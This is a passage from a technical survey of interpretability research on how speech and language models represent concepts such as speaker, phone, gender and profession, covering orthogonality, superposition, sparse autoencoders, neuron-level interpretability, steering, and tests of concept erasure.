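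- **Intervention:** adding a steering vector changes the concept.

These senses involve a context vector, which a language model computes from the text so far, and an output vector for each word. The larger the dot product of the two, the more probable the word. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" works as a probe because its dot product with the context vector shows which of the two words is more probable. Adding a steering vector to the context vector should change the gender of the next word without changing other concepts.

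Park and colleagues connect the probe to the steering vector through an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into one number and so determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The dot product is one example. The general form is xᵀMy, where M is symmetric and xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can change while the other stays the same. A word's gender and its language are separable, since "king" can become "queen" or the French "roi". Under a causal inner product, all separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate this product, they set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the vectors, as LEACE does, and then taking the ordinary dot product. Multiplying the probe by M gives the steering vector.

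The definition makes separable concepts perpendicular, so the only thing left to test is whether this estimate does too. Park and colleagues found that it did for concepts such as gender and translation in the language model LLaMA 2 7B. But Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that random concepts are also nearly perpendicular. The similarity of 0.13 between speaker and phone directions raised the same problem. Whitening alone can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

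The theory also covers only the last layer, just before the model chooses a word, while most interpretability work, including most of the speech experiments, concerns earlier layers. It also needs pairs of opposites, but some concepts have no opposite word, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

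Orthogonality depends on the choice of inner product, and two feature directions can stop being perpendicular without any change in the network's output. Suppose a network stores the speaker in the first number of a vector and the phone in the second, so the speaker direction is (1, 0) and the phone direction is (0, 1). If we replace every vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the replacement, the output stays the same. The speaker direction is still (1, 0), but the phone direction becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees. Both concepts are still as easy to read, since the probe (1, −1) gives the speaker and (0, 1) gives the phone.

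Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which replacements only change the description. These replacements form a mathematical group, meaning that doing two in a row, or undoing one, gives another member of the set. They compare three such groups.

| Replacements that count as harmless | What they preserve |
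|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | lengths, distances, angles |
| The same, plus scaling everything by one factor | angles, but not absolute lengths |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | lines and the dimension of subspaces, but not angles or lengths |

Researchers who report that two directions are perpendicular usually don't mention that this excludes general linear maps of the representation, which can change the angle between directions. The claim that a probe can read a feature doesn't need this restriction, because a newly fitted probe can adapt to any invertible linear map.

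An invertible linear map A also changes steering vectors and probes differently, taking a steering vector v to Av and a probe w to (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. In the example, the speaker direction stayed at (1, 0) while the speaker probe changed from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Steering vectors and probes are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao and colleagues show that no rule can match probes to steering vectors consistently under all linear maps unless someone first chooses an inner product.

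The architecture limits this choice. In a Transformer's attention layers, each position computes a "query" and a "key", and the network uses only the dot products between queries and keys. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by (Λᵀ)⁻¹ leaves every dot product unchanged. Two sets of weights can therefore compute the same function with different angles between their query vectors, so those angles can't be a property of the function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so Yao and colleagues conclude that the change gives no reason to reject claims about angles there.

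Mohamed and colleagues measured orthogonality in the outputs of whole layers, so the objection about queries and keys doesn't affect their results. But they still assume that the model's own coordinates have the right geometry. PCA ranks directions by variance, and stretching the space can change the ranking.

### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a 768-dimensional HuBERT vector could hold at most 768 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This can work if few features are active at the same time.

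Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. When two are active, the readings are 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the third. A threshold of 0.25 correctly identifies the active features in both cases. But if all three are active, their vectors add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no features at all.

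*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the network's vector is a sum Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the direction along which the network writes it. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a direction bᵢ for reading it, so that the dot product of bᵢ with the vector is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

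Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover them from k·log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For a linear decoder, k²·log m dimensions are enough and at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on the error. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function, as in a layer of a real network, doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed by much.

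The number of features that fit can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If k, the number of features active at once, is fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features. But doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions. If 50 features were active in each HuBERT frame, k² would be 2,500, more than three times HuBERT's 768 dimensions, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee room for any extra features. However, the theorem requires accurate readings for every possible combination of k features, while a real network needs them only for the combinations that occur.

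The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, which are nearly perpendicular, and reads each feature along the same direction that writes it. But Garg and colleagues also prove that neither property is necessary. Consider this arrangement in four dimensions:

| Concept | Direction that writes it | Direction that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
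| Phone | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

A frame with speaker value s and phone value p has the vector (s, p, 3s + 3p, 0). Its dot product with the speaker's reading direction is exactly s, and its dot product with the phone's is exactly p. Yet the two writing directions have a similarity of 0.9, which is an angle of only 26 degrees, and so do the two reading directions. The writing and reading directions for the same feature have a similarity of 0.1 and are 84 degrees apart. The general construction likewise starts from nearly perpendicular directions, then adds one long shared vector to all the writing directions and a different one to all the reading directions. The only strict requirement is that each feature's reading direction be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions.

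This matters for speech because the average vectors of speakers differ along the writing direction. In the example, removing the speaker's writing direction would remove 81% of the variance between phones, so cumulative residual variance, Mohamed and colleagues' measure of orthogonality, would be very low. But the remaining vector, p·(−0.9, 1, 0.3, 0), contains no speaker information, and the old phone probe still reads exactly p from it. So overlap between averages doesn't prove that two concepts are hard to separate. Speaker and phone averages are nearly orthogonal, which linear reading doesn't require.

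Limiting the length of the vectors restores near-orthogonality. The strange geometry in the example depends on the long shared parts, which make each vector √10 (about 3.2) units long. If no writing or reading vector is longer than γ, the similarity between a feature's writing and reading directions must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = √10 and no error, this minimum is 0.1, the value in the example. As γ falls to 1 and the error to 0, this similarity approaches 1 for each feature, and different features can't point in similar directions.

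Short vectors don't guarantee nearly perpendicular directions if the readings are inaccurate. With γ = 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound Garg and colleagues prove allows two features to have a similarity of 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages long vectors and might be one reason trained networks often have nearly perpendicular directions.

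### The circular path of word timing

A feature can also have a shape that no straight direction captures. For example, HuBERT's averaged vectors trace a circle over the course of a word. Naowarat and colleagues found this circle in all ten trained models they tested, including wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, Whisper's encoder and the audio codec Mimi. The circle lies in a PCA plane that accounts for 54% to 79% of the variance between the averages. In HuBERT, the angle around the circle rises almost exactly in proportion to the fraction of the word that has passed (R² = 0.983).

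A frame that falls a fraction t of the way through the word lies near (cos 2πt, sin 2πt), multiplied by a radius. The first coordinate is 0 both a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so it can't be used to tell those moments apart. Every other direction in the plane also gives the same value at two different moments. Recovering the time requires both coordinates and a nonlinear step that converts them into an angle.

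The circle also helps to locate words. An algorithm that marks a word boundary each time the path through HuBERT's plane completes a turn reached an F-score of 64.3% on LibriSpeech. The F-score combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of marked boundaries that are correct. The best published method based on sudden changes between neighbouring frames scored 43.9%. The comparison is uneven because Naowarat and colleagues used labelled word boundaries to find the plane.

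The circle contradicts completeness if a feature has to be a single direction. It is compatible with the weaker claim that a feature occupies a small linear subspace, which here has two dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues examined only the top two dimensions, so timing might also be readable along a single direction in the other dimensions. Language models have similar exceptions. Lee and colleagues list circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in three other models.

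### Sparse autoencoders on speech

Every method so far needs labels, or at least a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find features without either. It turns a vector x into a long list of feature activations, f = σ(W₁x + b₁), and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Because σ sets all but the largest activations to 0 and training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. The rows of W₁ are reading directions and the columns of W₂ are writing directions, and in practice they differ.

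In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT base and Whisper small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the 768 dimensions of the layer's output vector, and uses 50 per frame on average.

If a dictionary reflects the network's real features, training a second autoencoder from a different random start should find most of the same ones. Aparin and colleagues count a feature as recurring if it and some feature of the second autoencoder are both active on more than half of the frames where either is active. If each is active on 100 frames and they share 70, the overlap is 70 out of 130, or 54%, so the feature counts as recurring. The table gives the share of HuBERT's features that recurred.

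| Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

According to the paper's summary, over 50% of features recur across random starts. For speech, that is true only in layers 10 and 12, and the comparison covers HuBERT but not Whisper. In layer 1, where earlier studies often found the speaker easiest to recognise, 93% of the features depend on the random start. At most 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a match in Whisper in any layer compared.

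Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and probes can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Comparing AudioSAE with an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained HuBERT would show how much of the structure in AudioSAE comes from the speech model's training.

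### Phones, gender and accent in the dictionary

Aparin and colleagues report that erasing a concept takes only 19% to 27% of the features. Both figures come from one experiment on the last layer of HuBERT, which used recordings of five people pronouncing the letters of the alphabet. The researchers removed features one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished the letter "A" from other vowels, and trained a new classifier after each removal. The lower figure is the share they had removed (1,152 features) when "A" became almost unrecognisable, and the upper figure is the share they could remove before the other vowels also became harder to recognise.

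The gap between those two points is evidence of some separation, but the numbers depend on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier failed after Aparin and colleagues removed only 160 to 400 features. They prefer the larger figure from the unpenalised classifier, because a penalised one may miss information that is still there. But the unpenalised classifier had more features than training examples, and its training often didn't converge.

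One or two autoencoder features were enough to identify a vowel with high accuracy, while erasing it took over a thousand. The phone subspaces that Naowarat and colleagues took from a probe's weights showed the same asymmetry. One or two of HuBERT's original 768 dimensions were also enough to identify a vowel, so the concentration in a few features is not due to the autoencoder.

Other traits show the same pattern. Aparin and colleagues found that the best 10 to 150 features captured most of the information about gender or background noise, while telling apart five accents or five emotions took 500 to 3,000. To remove the information, they had to suppress about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. They suggest that an accent depends on many cues at once, including phones and intonation.

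For phones in general, they labelled a feature with a phone if that phone occurred in more than half of the frames that activated the feature. They then counted a new frame as correct if at least one of its active features had the right label. By this measure, 92% of frames were correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The test is lenient because dozens of features are active in each frame, and a frame counts as correct even if most of its labels are wrong.

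AudioSAE did not test speaker recognition. Gender and accent are only parts of a speaker's identity, so its results can't show whether a sparse dictionary would succeed where the speaker subspaces failed. Testing that would require removing the speaker features and training a verifier on new speakers.

### Steering speaker traits

Two studies of neural audio codecs come closer to the question of voice and words. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) averaged each codec's vectors over a recording and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. They then trained classifiers to tell North American from British accents, using either only which features were active or only how strong the activations were, in descending order. The table shows how far each classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 100) fell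 below that of a classifier using the codec's original vectors. It covers autoencoders with twice as many features as the vector has numbers, at the lowest level of feature activity tested.

| Codec | All feature information | Which features are active | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| Mimi | 6.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4.5 | 7.2 | 23.8 |
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 17.3 | 39.1 | 19.6 |

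Mimi and SpeechTokenizer learned partly by imitating self-supervised speech models, and in these codecs the accent shows mainly in which features are active. DAC and EnCodec learned to reproduce the sound, and in them the strength of each feature's activation is more informative. This fits the idea that an accent is partly a choice of phones and partly a quality of sound. Wang and colleagues use the fall in the score as a measure of interpretability, but it only measures how much accent information survives the autoencoder, so a dictionary that preserved the accent without separating it from other information could score just as well.

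In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed features and measured the effect with automatic classifiers. For each trait, they picked the 30 features most typical of one group and the 30 most typical of the other, suppressed one set, raised the other, and turned the result back into sound. Changing female voices to male worked in all five codecs, and the reverse worked well in three. Older voices became younger more reliably than younger ones became older, and results for accents were uneven. Changing random features in Mimi had much smaller effects.

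The word error rate generally rose as well. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected features don't fully isolate the trait. That is plausible, but large changes to the activations could also damage speech by producing vectors unlike those the decoder was trained on.

A result that looks stronger comes from Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) replaced the activation of single features and checked whether the model's answers changed. The answer changed from female to male in 61% of cases with sparse features, compared with 9% with individual numbers from the original vector. Individual numbers are a weak baseline, however. A more natural one is the difference between the average vectors for male and female speech, which also combines many numbers into one direction and needs no autoencoder.

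### Evidence that neurons are already clean

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study. In 2023, Anthropic cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each feature its own packs unrelated features into the same neuron.

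In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata helped find the original examples in InceptionV1 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay's main number comes from audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

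The number depends on what counts as a single function. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes it look less pure. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and advises against relying on a single score. The essay explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that came to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

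Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret.

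In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

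The two studies could therefore classify the same neuron differently. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes unrelated topics, but its output has a single effect, which is to make the word "John" more likely.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds that few neurons matter for any given token. In a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, keeping the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks and setting the rest to 0 raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed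 per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction therefore involves more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

These results don't contradict Faisal and colleagues' finding that the original numbers in Qwen2-Audio's vectors were hard to interpret. Faisal and colleagues examined the residual stream, while Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap studied the hidden units inside each layer. Each hidden unit adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

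Even if each MLP neuron has a well-defined function, the residual stream still has superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons each, nearly 459,000 in all, and they write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so most of their directions have to overlap.

Finding a neuron that responds to only one concept also gives little evidence about whether that concept is confined to a few neurons. A network might have a thousand neurons that each respond only to one kind of voice, and anyone who wanted to hide the speaker would still have to switch off all of them. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts in language models. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

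## Whether the speech findings carry over to larger models

Speech researchers can test a speaker direction on people whose recordings they didn't use to find it. Researchers who find a direction for truthfulness in a language model often have no equally clear test, so the speech results matter to them mainly as an analogy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Speaker and content are a favourable case for separation. They vary almost independently from frame to frame, and corpora label both.
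2. Even so, much of HuBERT's speaker information lies outside any small subspace estimated from other speakers, although its speaker and phone directions are nearly orthogonal.
3. The concepts of interest in larger models are no easier to separate.
4. Therefore, finding a direction for a concept in a larger model doesn't show that the model stores the concept only there.

One counterexample in a text model is enough to support the conclusion as a warning about what finding a direction proves, even without the analogy. But predicting that most concepts in larger models extend beyond the directions found for them requires all three premises.

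### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues found such a counterexample in BERT. They used short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. They estimated a gender direction from one set of biographies, trained new linear probes on a second set and tested them on a third. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

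| Method for finding the direction | Gender accuracy using only the direction | Gender accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random | 60.3% | 99.1% |

Either of the first two directions alone predicts gender as accurately as the whole vector does (99.1%), but removing the probe's direction has hardly more effect than removing a random one.

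The LEACE result gives more reason to think concepts can be found in one place, because erasing a single well-chosen direction removes most of the information a linear probe can use. The BERT results therefore confirm the warning but give less support to the prediction.

Erasing profession with LEACE also makes gender harder to predict. A probe's error rate for gender rises from 0.9% to 15.1%, but stays at 0.9% when the same number of random directions are removed, so the two concepts overlap. The overlap barely shows in the reverse test, where erasing gender raises the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, because a single direction can't overlap much with the 28 classes of profession. Some of the effect on gender may come from the uneven distribution of men and women across these professions rather than from BERT.

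Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on BERT models fine-tuned to recognise professions. The last column below gives the share of a probe's advantage over guessing that remains after LEACE.

| Model | Concept | Whole vector | After LEACE | Guessing | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | gender | 99.1% | 58.6% | 53.5% | 11% |
| BERT | profession | 74.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | gender | 96.1% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 35% |
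| Fine-tuned BERT | profession | 84.1% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 15% |

Fine-tuning made gender slightly harder to read from the whole vector but harder to erase with LEACE. It also seems to have spread profession across the vector. Before fine-tuning, a probe given a random subspace with one dimension per profession was right 53.4% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84.1% of the time, the same as a probe given the whole vector. Developers nearly always fine-tune larger models before release, so a subspace that contains a concept in the original model may not contain it in the released one.

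### Is speech an easy case?

Speaker and content aren't fully independent, since accent, timing and wording all help to identify people. This dependence can't explain why 40 dimensions were enough for known speakers in HuBERT but failed for new ones, because the dependence between speaker and phone was the same in both tests. If it did explain HuBERT's leakage, the leakage would reflect how people talk, and we would learn little from it about how networks store concepts.

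The comparison with text is a stronger objection. Aparin and colleagues note that erasing a speech concept from their sparse autoencoders took hundreds to thousands of features, while earlier researchers needed only tens of features to remove gender or occupation from text models. These numbers come from different studies and depend heavily on the classifier, but they agree with the BERT table, where LEACE leaves at most 35% of a probe's advantage, compared with 67% for speakers and 27% for phones in HuBERT. Naowarat and colleagues warn that scores for different tasks and models are hard to compare. Speech is a favourable case because its concepts have labels and are nearly independent, but those concepts may be spread more widely than many concepts in text.

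A linear subspace might also fail to capture speaker information. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) also factorises WavLM's vectors into shared content and a transformation for each speaker. Changing single dimensions of this factorised form and converting the result back into sound gave targeted control over pitch and loudness. Speaker and content may therefore be well organised even if no fixed subspace holds the speaker information. That would weaken the claim that HuBERT mixes them up, but the warning would still hold, because a speaker direction would still capture only part of what the model stores.

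### Concepts with two values

Truth has only two classes, true and false, while a speaker subspace has to work for any number of voices, including ones that nobody sampled. Two results suggest that the number of classes matters. The first is LEACE's near success with gender in BERT. The second is an experiment on five language models in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where the concept was whether the model's answer was correct. The experiment removed one direction, chosen to make the concept as unreadable as possible, and measured the chance that a classifier would rank a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). That chance fell from 0.918 to 0.498 in Mistral 7B and from 0.941 to 0.479 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

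The same experiment tested iterative nullspace projection, the older method that had left part-of-speech information in BERT. After 32 rounds, the score was still 0.72 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. As in BERT, which directions were removed mattered more than how many. A researcher who used only the iterative method would have concluded that correctness is spread over many directions.

These tests and most of the speech experiments use linear probes, so they may understate leakage. He and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on yes-or-no attributes of faces in four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on new pictures, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, while a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

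Erasure can also fail within groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests several erasure methods on data that includes biographies labelled with gender and profession. Most methods kept linear leakage within a set limit across the biographies as a whole, but probes trained separately on each profession could still recover gender.

Some concepts with two labels also cover a wide variety of cases. A statement can be false about medicine, geography, the speaker's intentions or many other things, and researchers can collect only a sample of such statements. A direction estimated from false statements about cities might work as poorly for false statements about medicine as a subspace estimated from 40 readers does for 40 other readers. The two-value objection is therefore strongest for concepts such as grammatical number, where a modest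 sample covers most of the variety.

### Size, training and type of input

A language model learns to predict text, and its vectors have several times as many dimensions as HuBERT base's. The extra dimensions might let it give each concept its own subspace or store more copies of everything, and size alone doesn't favour either outcome.

Findings may not carry over between speech and text even within one model. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), Modica, Landin and colleagues studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on speech that HuBERT had converted into discrete units. They gave it facts to complete, such as the capital of Italy, and added noise to the vectors for the subject ("Italy"). They then restored the original vectors one part at a time to see which parts brought back the answer.

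Restoring vectors at the subject had a strong effect with written prompts, as it did in the original Llama 2, but a much weaker and more diffuse effect with spoken prompts. The speech was synthesised and covered a single set of facts, so poor recognition of names may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is a reason to test language models directly instead of relying on the analogy with speech models.

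### Changing one fact about a city

An early direct test measured whether researchers could change one attribute of a thing without changing its others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used Llama 2 7B and five kinds of things, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. The test for a city's continent works like this:

1. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers replace one part of its vector for Paris, such as a subspace, with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part holds the continent, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
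2. They make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". If the part holds only the continent, the answer is still "French".

The overall score averages the success rates on the two steps. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, because it would always fail the first and pass the second. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5%. The table gives scores on data that the researchers didn't use to find the part of the vector.

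| How the method finds the part | Score |
|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Linear probe trained against an eraser | 48.8% |
| Subspace trained to pass the first step | 56.5% |
| Subspace trained to pass both steps | 60.1% |

The methods that learn from actual replacements did best, and the sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than making no change. Sparse autoencoders have improved since 2024, so that comparison is dated. The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage because it rebuilds the vector imperfectly.

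The attributes that resisted separation are more informative. Even with the best method, changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. The link between country and language is unsurprising, since they depend on each other in the world. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than the other related pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss, though both take the same kinds of values. Being nearly independent in the world was apparently not enough to make them separate in the model.

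Larger subspaces changed the intended attribute more often but also disturbed the other attributes more. Naowarat and colleagues point out that HuBERT's speaker subspaces have a similar trade-off.

### Directions for languages

Language identity is more like speaker identity than a yes-or-no concept, because there are thousands of languages and some resemble each other. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied eight languages in Qwen3-4B and two other models. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations to get a direction. They then compared these directions using Park and colleagues' causal inner product.

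When two language pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly perpendicular. Whitening alone can produce this result, so Marinov and colleagues concentrate on the exceptions, which follow similarities between the languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also helps to tell French text from Spanish. Directions involving German overlap with a direction for capital letters because German capitalises its nouns.

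Languages in one family lie roughly at the corners of a simplex, which for four languages is a tetrahedron. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the direction from English to German would be perpendicular to the direction from Dutch to Swedish. If some languages are closer together than others, the tetrahedron is irregular and those directions may not be perpendicular.

The orthogonality result for Qwen3-4B is therefore much the same as for the speech models. But Marinov and colleagues didn't test whether the language is contained in these directions, because they didn't remove them and train new probes on what was left.

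### Speaker and content inside audio language models

Language models that accept sound can be compared more closely with HuBERT because they contain the same two concepts. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate speech encoder. A single linear map turns every 40 milliseconds of sound into a vector of 3,840 numbers, which the language model's 48 layers then process. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer using TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences with hand-marked phones. The table gives accuracy for speakers and F1 scores for phones and gender, all out of 100.

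| Property | Best layer | Score there | Score at layer 24 | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker (462 people) | 6 | 99.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Phone (57 classes) | 11 | 64.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Gender | 8 | 99.8 | over 94 | 99.8 |

In several large speech models, the speaker becomes easier to recognise again in later layers. In Gemma, the speaker becomes almost impossible to recognise, with a final accuracy of 0.4%. That is about what someone would get from gender alone, by always naming the same man for male voices and the same woman for female ones (2 out of 462). This larger model therefore keeps gender, a coarse trait with two values, readable to the end, while the speaker's identity, which is open-ended, fades.

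A stronger probe or more speech might detect speaker information in the later layers, where it seemed to fade. TIMIT has ten sentences per speaker, so the probe had about eight examples of each person from which to learn weights for 3,840 numbers. The probes were also tested only on speakers they had trained on, which can be an easy task. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), 32 principal components of WavLM were enough to identify known speakers in a Mandarin corpus with 99.8% accuracy. Neither experiment tested whether a subspace found from some speakers contains the information about others.

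Other studies suggest that audio information occurs at several positions in these models. In *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), probes recovered spoken commands from the vectors for the written prompt with 80.5% to 86.8% accuracy in three models, so the information had spread from the audio positions to the text positions. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that voice traits are most readable in layers 0 to 6 when researchers average the vectors at the audio positions. *AudioLens* (2025) examined the last word of the prompt in two Qwen audio models and found gender concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. These layer numbers don't conflict, because the methods and models differ, but a direction found at one position may describe only one copy of the information.

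### What a probe needs

Only reading a concept from a model requires little separation. The concept can overlap with others or exist in many copies, as long as the probe works on the kind of data it will be used on. The probe mainly needs to be tested on new people, topics and recordings. Containment matters only if the model changes, for example if fine-tuning removes the copy that the probe reads but leaves another.

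A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested audio language models on recordings paired with text that wrongly described the speaker. In Qwen2-Audio, a linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly at the point where the sound enters the language model. Yet the model nearly always followed the text, and by one estimate the text contributed 18 times as much to its answers as the audio.

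However, the audio information was still useful. When the researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the false claim in layers 10 to 21, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%.

A similar gap appears for speaking style. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, such as whispering and laughing, and tested its probes on speakers left out of training. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes were right 78% to 80% of the time throughout the language model, but the model's own answers named the style correctly 19.7% of the time, when guessing would score 14.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also learned to generate speech, reached 53.7%. Part of the gap may come from the test, since the probes chose among seven labels while the models had to describe the tone in their own words.

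Fine-tuning closes much of the gap in recognising individual people. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-SP*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni could tell if two recordings came from the same speaker. Its equal error rate fell from 32.0% to 4.4% after fine-tuning. But they retrained the audio encoder as well as the language model, so the improvement may come partly from new speaker information and not only from better use of the information the model already had.

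Audio models can also make good use of sound. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) silenced recordings that Qwen3-Omni had answered questions about correctly, then copied the vectors from the original audio into the model's run on the silent version. They found that the model relied on the information at the audio positions and that its answer was fixed before the last fifth of its layers. A probe alone can't distinguish this case from Qwen2-Audio's failure to use the speaker's gender.

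### What erasure needs

Erasing a concept is the most demanding use because the concept must not be decodable from what remains, and the removal must leave other concepts intact.

The test should use newly trained probes, at least one of them nonlinear. It should include data that wasn't used to fit the eraser and, for open-ended concepts, classes that weren't used either. It should also check within groups, such as a single profession or a single phone. In a language model, researchers also have to check other positions and later layers, because the model may have copied the concept there before the erasure. Even if the erasure passes all these checks, a better attacker might still recover the concept.

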